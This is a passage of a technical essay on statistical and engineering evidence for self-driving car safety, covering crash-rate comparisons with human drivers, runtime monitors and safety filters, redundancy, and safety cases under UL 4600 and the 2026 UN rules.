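*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which old evidence is worth even less. A car runs the same software in the same city, but in summer instead of winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In the paper's calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so this ratio doesn't apply directly to a retrained network.

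Carrying evidence over depends on assumptions that the driving record can't support. The 90% has to come from elsewhere, for example by running both versions through the same scenarios and checking how often past updates passed such tests but later caused problems. The roads and traffic must also stay comparable, and each version's death rate must be roughly constant while it is in use.

Zhao and colleagues suggest one reason the rate might stay constant even if the network learns online. A simple safety subsystem that doesn't learn could prevent most of the harm from the network's mistakes. They call this a first approximation, because a changed network makes different mistakes, and the subsystem may be worse at catching them.

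### Software that changes every day

Waymo's reported total of driverless miles rose from 220.6 million at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, or about 557,000 miles a day. If such a fleet received new software every day and evidence from earlier versions didn't count, a day without a death would rule out only death rates above one per 186,000 miles, about 500 times the human rate. A single version would need nearly three days of crash-free driving to show that it matched the human crash rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, and 16 months without a death to show that it matched the human death rate.

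Carrying evidence over helps only if the assessor is extremely sure of each update. In the example of good and bad versions, the assessor would have to be about 99.97% sure of every daily update to keep confidence at 95%. At 99.9%, confidence would gradually fall to 83%. At 99%, it would fall towards zero, because each update would add more doubt than a day's driving could remove. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since some updates repair faults. Apart from such repairs, only driving more miles per day would make up the lost confidence.

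Gathering enough evidence is much harder for self-learning cars that each change separately. A car that covers 10,000 miles a year drives about 27 miles a day. If evidence from before a car's latest change no longer counts, a day without a death rules out only rates above one death every nine miles.

### The largest comparisons with human drivers

Waymo publishes the largest comparison itself, on its Safety Impact page. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways.

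The largest independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in four cities and human drivers drove about 222 billion miles in the same places. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the crash counts and treat the human rates as exact.

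| Outcome | Waymo, 271.3 million miles | IIHS, about 50 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes a person would normally report to the police | Not among the main results | 68% fewer (interval 60 to 76%) |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer (79 to 85%) | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer (85 to 99%) | Not among the published results |

The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had only about 3 such crashes, against 58 expected at the human rate. The other reductions rest on larger numbers, but they vary between crash types. Waymo reports these figures for some of the crashes that caused injuries:

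| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement of these types. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. So in most of the remaining rear-end crashes, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo.

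Agreement between the two comparisons is encouraging because they handle unreported crashes differently. Waymo adjusts the injury rate for human drivers upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' crash descriptions and removed incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported. This left 22% of the 736 crashes across all the companies they studied, including 64 involving Waymo cars without a human driver.

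The IIHS study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's, but this method can't show how often the cars crash.

### One record for many software versions

Waymo's figures cover many software versions. The company says it generally pools all its driverless miles because dividing them into smaller groups would weaken the statistics. The fleet has grown, so recent versions account for more of the miles.

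A safety record averaged over many software versions is weak evidence about the one now on the road, because a bad version may barely change the average. Waymo has said it drives over 4 million miles a week. If one version matched the human injury-crash rate and drove 4 million miles before being replaced, it would be involved in about 15 injury crashes instead of 3. The overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%.

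But a company that updates its software every few weeks can still collect useful evidence about injuries from each version. A version that matches Waymo's average would probably have about 3 injury crashes in a week, and even 8 would be significantly fewer than the 15 expected at the human rate. Comparing the two snapshots of Waymo's page also isolates April to June 2026, when the cars were in about 27 injury crashes against 161 expected.

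The pooled record is also evidence about how Waymo develops its software, since many successive updates have gone through its tests without raising the average injury rate anywhere near the human level. An assessor could use this to justify some confidence in the next update, provided it goes through the same process and is not unusually large.

For fleet learning, the claim that frequent change destroys evidence is therefore too broad for injuries but largely right for deaths. It is also right for cars that learn separately, without a common test before each change. Waymo's record can't show that online learning would be equally safe.

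### The choice of human benchmark

Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. A comparison with all American driving would be unfair, so both studies use human crashes from the same areas. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This adjustment doesn't account for the time of day, and the cities have little snow, so the results may not apply to winter in Chicago or to motorways.

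The human benchmark can affect the reported crash reduction more than the cars' own crash rate does. Waymo's injury crash rate was similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human benchmarks were 6.71 and 1.95, so the reductions were 90% and 71%. Against the Phoenix benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be only 66%. The higher benchmark makes sense for San Francisco because dense city streets are more dangerous, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much it depends on the benchmark.

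IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate for all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco was only 35% lower than that of human drivers. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. These figures include crashes without injuries and cover an earlier period, so they don't contradict Waymo's own figures, but they are a reason not to rely on a single headline number.

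The comparison also depends on how crashes are counted and adjusted. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with the first figure would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries in human drivers' crashes works in its favour, raising its improvement from about 74% to 82%.

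Human benchmarks also include drunk and tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re examined the effect of car age in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles. Compared only with vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so car age explains little of the difference.

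A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be harder to meet, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If those crashes disappeared and the mileage stayed the same, the human death rate would fall to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need about 470 million miles without a death. The average driver is a suitable benchmark for estimating the effect on public safety today, but people may reasonably expect a new machine to drive more like a careful driver.

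The International Transport Forum adds that authorities should look at how risks change for different groups, as well as overall. A car that protected its passengers but hit more cyclists could still reduce the overall risk. Waymo's figures show large reductions in risk for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which partly answers this concern, but they don't show whether children or wheelchair users benefit equally.

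### From injuries to deaths

Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't pass their test. Waymo counts deaths among serious injuries without listing them separately, and acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The miles also come from many software versions.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list discussion of Kalra and Paddock's report, Peter Bishop (2016) argued that crashes might be a more important measure than deaths, because seat belts and airbags would still stop many crashes from becoming fatal, whoever was driving. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that the comparison would be valid only if the automated cars met the same range and frequency of conditions as human-driven cars.

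Crash rates can also be a misleading guide to death rates if the software makes different mistakes from people. Suppose a car has 80% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but each crash is five times as likely to be fatal. It would then have as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers. This could happen if the software prevented minor collisions in traffic but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian when the car was travelling at full speed.

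Waymo's figures so far suggest the opposite. Serious injuries occurred in about 1.6% of its injury crashes, compared with nearly 6% in the human benchmark. Some of its cars were empty when they crashed, which reduces the number of people who could be hurt, but crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. These results make a lower death rate likely on similar city streets, but they are weaker evidence for motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

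### Failures that affect every car at once

The mileage formula assumes that each mile is an independent test. That assumption is doubtful for a fleet with shared software, because the same unusual event can cause many cars to fail on the same day. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) studies how such links between failures affect what an assessor can conclude.

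A fleet could have a fault that appears only in a rare kind of flood, which occurs on one day in 1,000, and causes 30 deaths each time. At 557,000 miles a day, the fleet would average about 5.4 deaths per 100 million miles over the long term, five times the human rate. Yet it would have a 61% chance of driving 275 million miles without encountering such a flood. The formula would then give 95% confidence that the fleet was at least as safe as human drivers.

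Adding more cars in the same city would provide little more evidence about floods, because they would all encounter the same flood. Driving in more places and seasons would help, and so would simulating floods. Assessors should therefore ask how many separate storms, heatwaves, road closures and map updates a fleet has been through, as well as how many miles it has driven.

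## Limiting and monitoring the system while it drives

Tests and road driving before release can't cover every flood, fog bank or fallen load, so many developers also limit what the car may do during the drive. In the usual design, the learned component proposes a path or a command, and a simpler, conventionally verified component, called a runtime monitor, checks the proposal and can override it.

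The design is attractive because a small checker is much easier to verify than a large network. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on a 2024 seminar of safety experts. Participants thought it unlikely that anyone could model a neural network formally, but expected formal methods to help with monitors and "safety wrappers" around it. In an article from Hannover Messe, the software-testing specialist Peter Liggesmeyer compares the conventional software to a trapeze artist's safety net.

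*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement that ISO and IEC recommend in TR 5469. The learned component and a backup system both calculate commands continuously. A monitor checks whether the car is within predefined safety conditions, and a switch passes on one of the two commands. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for logic that supervises and limits the AI, possibly with a backup that contains no AI.

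### From detection to a safe state

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the learned component's path leads into a stationary lorry. The safety layer has to complete four steps:

1. **Detection.** The monitor finds that the path and the lorry overlap.
2. **Decision.** It works out whether the evidence is strong enough to intervene. Some monitors wait for the same result in several camera frames.
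3. **Switch.** The backup takes control of the brakes and steering. It needs a usable plan at that moment, which is why it has to run continuously.
4. **Safe state.** The car carries out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which ends in a *minimal risk condition*, usually a standstill somewhere reasonably safe.

A correct alarm can still come too late. At 72 km/h, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If the lorry is exactly 25 metres away and the first three steps take half a second, the car travels 10 metres before it brakes and hits the lorry at about 45 km/h.

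The right safe state depends on the road. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a paper from 11 car and technology companies, treats minimal risk conditions separately for traffic jams, motorways, cities and car parks. Stopping in the lane does little harm in a traffic jam, but a car stopped in a motorway lane at night is a hazard. A backup system for motorways may have to drive the car another kilometre to reach a lay-by, so it needs working perception, steering and power as well as brakes.

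A safety layer can detect a problem in time and still fail because its backup controller is too weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 simulated runs in which a safety layer failed to rescue the mission. Detection was late or missing in only 9 of them, and the paper attributes the failures mainly to a backup controller that could not recover in dense traffic or on awkward routes.

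### A minimum following distance

A safety envelope is a set of rules that defines how close the car may come to danger. One of the best known is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape another car that swerves into it.

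RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, and it must not insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. For following another car in the same direction, the minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

where v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

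Take two cars at 30 metres per second, with assumed values of 0.5 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 5 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for B. The minimum distance is

15 + 0.25 + 31² ÷ 10 − 30² ÷ 16 = 55.1 metres

It depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 55 metres |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 66 metres |
| Response time is 1 second | 77 metres |
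| Rear car can only be sure of braking at 4 m/s² | 79 metres |
| Front car may stop instantly | 111 metres |

RSS therefore also catches close following at a steady speed, which time to collision misses.

Once the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must begin its "proper response". It has the response time ρ to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. After stopping, it may not move off until the gap is safe.

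Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car following this rule never hits the front car, provided that the front car doesn't brake harder than B or reverse. The rear car starts with a safe gap. When the gap reaches the minimum, the formula guarantees enough room for the proper response, which ends either with a safe gap or at a standstill. The same argument applies the next time the gap reaches the minimum. In traffic, the car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest one.

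Other researchers have examined the rules with formal verification. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane, where both have to brake.

The proof doesn't determine which values to use. A large B covers more emergencies, but a car that left 111 metres on a busy motorway would obstruct traffic, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. They also suggest different values for wet roads, ice and snow, so the car would have to recognise ice before it needs to brake on it.

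Developers can apply similar rules to an end-to-end system without retraining it. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) places a guard between the model and the controls. Each rule sets a limit on the throttle, brake or steering, so an engineer can always find out which rule caused an intervention. But the guard depends on the model for its information about the scene.

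### Changing a command as little as possible

A safety filter from control theory adjusts an unsafe command instead of just rejecting it. The designer first defines a *safe set*, which contains every state from which the car can still avoid harm. For a stationary obstacle, the car is in the safe set if

D ≥ v² ÷ 2a

where D is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and a is now the strongest possible braking.

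In an example from Hess and colleagues, a car is 8 metres from an obstacle, travelling at 6 metres per second, and can brake at 5 m/s². The learned controller doesn't brake. The car needs 3.6 metres to stop, so the simplest filter lets the controller continue until 3.6 metres remain and then brakes as hard as possible. This avoids the crash, but the braking is abrupt. In other situations, control can switch rapidly between the learned controller and the backup, which engineers call chattering.

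A smoother filter uses a *control barrier function*, which measures how much room the car has left:

h = D − v² ÷ 2a

The filter limits how quickly this spare room may shrink. In the example, the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −2h

The less room there is, the more slowly the car may use it up. Among all the commands that obey the rule, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's command, by minimising

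(applied acceleration − proposed acceleration)²

For this car, the rule works out as

acceleration ≤ 10D ÷ v − v − 5

At 8 metres, the acceleration limit is +2.3 m/s², so the controller's command of zero passes unchanged. The limit reaches zero at 6.6 metres, and the filter starts to brake gently. At 5 metres, the car has slowed to about 5.7 m/s and must brake at 1.9 m/s² or harder. If the controller commanded braking of 3 m/s², the filter would not change it, but if it commanded 1 m/s², the filter would raise the braking only to 1.9 m/s².

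A *predictive* safety filter searches for a series of commands that begins as close as possible to the controller's command and ends with the car at a standstill. It doesn't need the full safe set in advance. In the version that Hess and colleagues tested, the filter looks 1.5 seconds ahead, and the car can slow by at most 7.5 metres per second in that time. If the car were going faster than that, the filter would find no valid plan, even if the obstacle were far away. Looking further ahead solves this but takes more computing time.

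The guarantee holds only if the assumptions behind it are true. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 6 metres to stop. The simplest filter would still intervene only when 3.6 metres remained, and the car would hit the obstacle at 3.8 m/s. A developer could assume wet-road braking at all times, but the filter would then intervene earlier than necessary on dry roads.

Safe sets are also hard to calculate for realistic traffic. The braking example has two variables, distance and speed, while a junction with several moving road users has dozens. The computation needed for the most exact method grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hess and colleagues warn that certifying a safe set can take as much work as validating the controller itself. The argument that a checker is simple is therefore strong for following distances but much weaker for a busy junction.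 They also assume that the car knows its own state and the harmful states exactly.

### Detecting unfamiliar input

A monitor can also check whether the learned component is in a situation it was not trained for, usually by examining the network's outputs or internal activity for signs of trouble. Robustness tests before release can suggest where trouble is likely, but the monitor has to detect it without a correct answer to compare against.

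*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real roads in daylight and darkness, rain and snow. Some scenes contained objects outside the known categories, such as ladders, office chairs and shopping carts. The researchers tested 26 combinations of lidar or lidar-and-camera networks with methods for spotting unknown objects, and found that adding cameras gave no consistent advantage.

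*SAFe* (2026) describes a detector that uses only camera images. The detector performs extremely well on a benchmark of small obstacles on the road surface, but much worse on a more varied one. It also needs 7.7 seconds to process each image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for missed objects rather than unusual ones. It tracks a lidar detector's internal activity over several frames and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in the corridor ahead.

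| Monitor | What it should find | Share found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in *DriveOSS* | Lidar points on unknown objects | 95% | 33% of points on known things |
| *SAFe*, small obstacles | Pixels showing obstacles | 95% | 0.04% of other pixels |
| *SAFe*, varied anomalies | Pixels showing unusual objects | 95% | 17 to 20% of other pixels |
| *TRIM* | Frames with a missed road user | 95% | 76% of other frames |
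| *TRIM* | Frames with a missed road user | 80% | 50% of other frames |
| *TRIM* | Frames with a missed road user | 50% | 24% of other frames |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A false alarm for a few lidar points may also matter less than one for a whole frame, because later software can ignore isolated points.

The results for *TRIM* are weaker than a detection rate of 95% suggests. In the test data, 918 of 6,019 frames contained a miss. At the 95% setting, the monitor would raise about 872 correct alarms and 3,872 false ones, so about 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it raised an alarm on every frame. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight extra signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

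The lidar detector's own confidence was worse than random guessing at predicting misses, probably because frames with misses tended to contain more objects and so were more likely to include at least one that the detector recognised with high confidence.

General-purpose AI models that can analyse video are not yet reliable at warning of danger on the road either. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 38.9 false warnings per harmless driving clip. In the dangerous clips, its most common mistake was to warn before the danger had begun. Newer models may do better, but a car would also need the warning within a fraction of a second.

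With error rates like these, most detectors of unfamiliar input shouldn't trigger an emergency stop by themselves. A car could still use them to slow down slightly, leave a larger gap or save the recording for its developers.

### Needless braking

Even a low rate of false alarms can make a car brake needlessly several times an hour. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.01% of them produce a false alarm, the car will brake for no reason 3 or 4 times an hour, and the car behind might hit it each time.

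Combining evidence over time reduces false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) reports that a filter over time cut them from 8.29% to 0.98% of frames during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. But a filter that waits for five frames at ten frames a second can add a half-second delay, which was enough to cause the collision with the lorry.

The car can also respond in stages. It might ease off the accelerator at the first sign of danger and brake hard only if the evidence persists. A false alarm then causes little disruption, and if the danger is real, the car is already slowing down before it brakes hard.

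Developers can also compare the outputs of several sensors. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports Mobileye's point that braking whenever any one of three sensors detects a hazard triples needless braking. If each sensor independently misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in 1 harmless situation in 1,000, the car would brake needlessly in about 3 harmless situations in 1,000, but all three sensors would miss the same hazard only once in a billion.

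| The car brakes if | Missed hazards | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor asks for it | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two sensors ask for it | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| All three sensors ask for it | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Majority voting looks like the best compromise, but it works only for yes-or-no questions. If three systems propose three different paths around a parked van, there may be no majority.

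### Systems from Mobileye and NVIDIA

Mobileye has a substitute for majority voting called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. In its example, the primary system predicts where the lane is, and the guardian checks whether that prediction is valid. If it is, the car uses it; otherwise, the car uses a separate prediction from the fallback system.

No single failure can leave the car with a wrong prediction. If the primary's prediction is wrong, the guardian rejects it and the fallback takes over. If the guardian wrongly rejects a good prediction, the fallback provides another. At least two of the three systems have to fail, and if each fails independently with probability ε, the probability of that is about 3ε². For ε = 1 in 1,000, that is 3 in a million.

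Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page in May 2026 that the testing organisation TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for SAE level 4, at which the car drives itself within its ODD without needing a human to take over. The certification is useful outside scrutiny of the method, but it doesn't establish how often two of the three systems fail together on the road.

NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two complete driving systems in parallel. According to NVIDIA's announcement, an end-to-end system does the core driving, while a classical system adds redundancy and safety limits. NVIDIA's product page describes the classical system as a safety-certified perception and planning system. Because it has its own perception, it should be less likely to repeat the end-to-end model's mistakes.

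*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes an evaluator that monitors confidence in real time and switches to the classical system if confidence drops. This works only if confidence falls when the model is wrong. The lidar detector that Yatbaz and colleagues studied didn't behave that way, although it was a different network and they used a simple measure of confidence.

Waymo's path-checking layer, by contrast, contains AI. The three companies' descriptions are good evidence that developers think independent checks are worthwhile, but not that the checks fail independently.

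### When both parts fail together

Suppose a learned system mishandles 1 hazard in 10,000, and a monitor misses 1 in 100. Over 100 million hazards, the learned system fails 10,000 times. If the monitor's failures are independent of the learned system's, it catches all but 100 of those cases, so the car mishandles one-hundredth as many hazards as it would without the monitor.

Now suppose both parts rely on cameras, and low sun causes a tenth of the learned system's failures. The monitor can't see in that light either, so it misses all 1,000 of these failures. It also misses 1% of the other 9,000, or 90, for a total of 1,090. That is nearly 11 times as many as before, so the monitor makes the car only about 9 times as safe.

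Making the monitor ten times as accurate in good light would reduce the total only from 1,090 to 1,009. Adding a radar that caught nine out of ten of the low-sun cases would reduce the total to 190.

Testing the monitor separately would not reveal the blind spot, because the blind spot would raise the monitor's measured error rate only from 1% to 1.001%. Out of 100 million hazards, the monitor misses about a million anyway, and the blind spot adds only about 1,000 more. Testers therefore have to run the monitor on cases where the learned system has failed. By the same calculation as for miles without a death, the monitor would have to catch every one of about 300 such cases for testers to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of them. The cases must also cover different causes, since 300 pictures of pedestrians in fog provide no evidence about low sun.

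Some claims about how little data is enough depend almost entirely on independence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one death per billion hours of driving, and argue that validation on about 100,000 hours of recorded data is enough if the car has redundant sensing systems. With two independent systems, each may fail about once in 32,000 hours, because

1/32,000 × 1/32,000 ≈ 1 in a billion

and about 95,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate for each. But if just 1% of one system's failures also affect the other, the combined rate is about 300 times the target.

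Using different sensors makes shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out. Heavy rain can affect both cameras and lidar, and two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail to recognise a person in an unusual costume. A fault in a shared power supply or map can disable two systems at once.

A monitor depends most directly on the system it checks when it gets its list of objects from that system. If the list leaves out a pedestrian, a path through the pedestrian appears clear, and both RSS and a perfect safety filter would allow it.

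Such a monitor can still catch planning errors, which may be common. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated collisions of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end model. In 95.9% of them, the model had detected the other road user before the crash. The figure for another model, SparseDrive, was 95.8%. A rule-based monitor using the same detections would therefore have had some warning in nearly every collision.

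That is a good reason to add a monitor, even one with shared perception, but the percentages don't show how many crashes it would prevent. A road user counted as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, and some detections may have come too late to brake. The scenarios were also designed to provoke collisions with another road user, so they may not reflect how often models overlook people in ordinary traffic.

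### The case for relying on the learned model

Some developers focus more on the learned model. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes how the car maker Rivian trains a large model to turn sensor data directly into a path, uses fleet data to find rare situations, and refines the model with reinforcement learning to make its driving safer and smoother.

A hand-designed backup may drive worse than the learned system it takes over from. Developers turned to end-to-end models partly because hand-designed systems struggled in complex scenes, so a monitor that intervenes in such a scene may hand control to the system less able to handle it. A rule can also block a good decision, such as crossing a solid line to get around a fallen tree. A second driving system also needs its own testing and updates, and every change to either system creates a new combination to verify.

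Training can also reduce dangerous behaviour. *DriveSafer* (2026) penalises unsafe driving during training and steers the model towards safer paths when it runs. This reduced catastrophic failures on a driving benchmark by 48%. A monitor that only brakes at the last moment could not improve planning in the same way.

But slightly more than half of those failures remained, and the researchers have not yet tested the method in a real car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that the public evidence for end-to-end systems consists mostly of benchmark results, not formal guarantees. It says practical systems will probably need some way to constrain or monitor the learned planner, which developers can add without giving up end-to-end learning.

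The objection about weak backups is convincing against handing over control whenever the model seems unsure, but less so against narrow limits such as a minimum following distance, where the rule is clear and braking is usually the right response. In complex manoeuvres, no simple rule separates good driving from bad, so safety still depends mostly on the learned model and the evidence from testing it.

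## Building and judging the safety case for approval

To win approval, a manufacturer has to argue in a safety case that its network tests, simulations, recorded mileage and monitor together justify putting the car on the road. An assessor then decides whether the argument is sound.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes a fact. An argument is the rule that connects the two by explaining why the evidence or a set of smaller claims is enough to accept the claim. Teams most easily neglect the argument. They write "the detector is good enough" and attach a test report without explaining why that test was the right one.

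Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the most common notation, claims are called "goals", arguments are called "strategies" and pieces of evidence are called "solutions". Other boxes give the context, such as the speeds and roads a goal applies to.

Assurance 2.0, a newer method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, adds side claims and defeaters. A *side claim* explains why a step in the argument is justified. A *defeater* is a reason why a claim might be false or a piece of evidence misleading. The team has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

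### A fragment for one learned function

A hypothetical shuttle bus drives itself through one district at up to 30 km/h. Its neural network has to detect pedestrians from 20 metres away. With half a second to react and braking of 5 m/s², the shuttle stops from top speed in about 11 metres. That leaves about 9 metres, which the shuttle covers in about one second, so the network can miss a person for that long without causing a collision.

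| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | The shuttle stops before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its lane |
| Argument | Claim 1 follows if the network detects the person in time and the shuttle then brakes as designed |
| Claim 1.1 | The network misses the person for more than a second in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters |
| Evidence for 1.1 | 3,000 recorded encounters without a miss that long |
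| Side claim for 1.1 | The encounters are independent of each other and typical of the district |
| Claim 1.2 | The shuttle stops within 11 metres of the point where the network reports a person |
| Evidence for 1.2 | Track tests on dry and wet roads |
| Counter-argument | The team recorded every encounter between April and September |

The figure of 3,000 comes from the same rule as the figure for miles without a death, and gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The counter-argument is against the side claim rather than the arithmetic, because in winter the sun is lower and people wear dark coats and carry umbrellas.

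If the team goes back in December and records 600 more encounters, again without a long miss, the result is reassuring but supports only a long-miss rate below 1 in 200. Adding these encounters to the summer recordings doesn't help, because the combined set would still come mostly from summer.

The team therefore limits the shuttle to 15 km/h from October to March. At that speed it stops in less than 4 metres, and the network has almost four seconds to detect the person. The team writes a separate winter version of claim 1.1 and records the remaining doubt that if the network misses someone for one second, it may miss them for all four. The assessor can accept this or ask for another 2,400 winter encounters.

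This fragment covers only one hazard. The safety case needs separate branches for a pedestrian who steps out 8 metres ahead and for a shuttle that brakes when no one is in its path.

### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It requires a safety case but sets no pass mark for driving and prescribes no particular tests. Most of it lists topics that the case must address, including the ODD, machine learning and its data, maintenance, software tools, and the behaviour of people in and around the vehicle. Some topics are mandatory, but a developer may leave out others after explaining why they don't apply. The standard also lists pitfalls, which are bad arguments that developers have been tempted to use.

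The list is useful mainly for reminding a team of what it would otherwise forget. The shuttle team might never have considered that a workshop could refit a camera slightly crooked, but would think of this when answering a prompt about maintenance. The danger of a long list is that a team can write a paragraph under every heading without making the product safer.

UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim remains true in use. For the shuttle, one indicator could be the number of times per 1,000 encounters that the network loses track of a pedestrian for more than a second. If the rate rises above 1, claim 1.1 is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

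### The UN rules of June 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, adopted its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26), also has to work with self-certification, and a late correction replaced "approval authority" with "assessment" in its text, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

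Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained this to WP.29 in March, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is because a fixed test for cut-ins at 60 km/h would show clearly how a system handles those cut-ins but little about how it handles anything else.

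The manufacturer needs a *safety management system*, meaning its procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility and controlling changes. An auditor can check whether these procedures exist and staff follow them. But a well-run company can still produce a bad detector, so the manufacturer must also write a safety case for the driving system itself.

The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to the summary of GTR 26 in GlobalAutoRegs. The draft guidance includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) notes that the draft rules let a regulator review the management system, evaluate the safety case and possibly run tests to confirm the results. After release, the manufacturer must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences and periodically report wider trends.

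The requirements cover ordinary driving, critical situations and failures. They include obeying traffic rules, reacting properly to emergency vehicles and dealing safely with the limits of the ODD. The system must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver".

### The competent and careful driver

Consumer Reports objects that comparing a driving system with an imaginary driver isn't enough without objective criteria. Those criteria are hard to get from crash statistics because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

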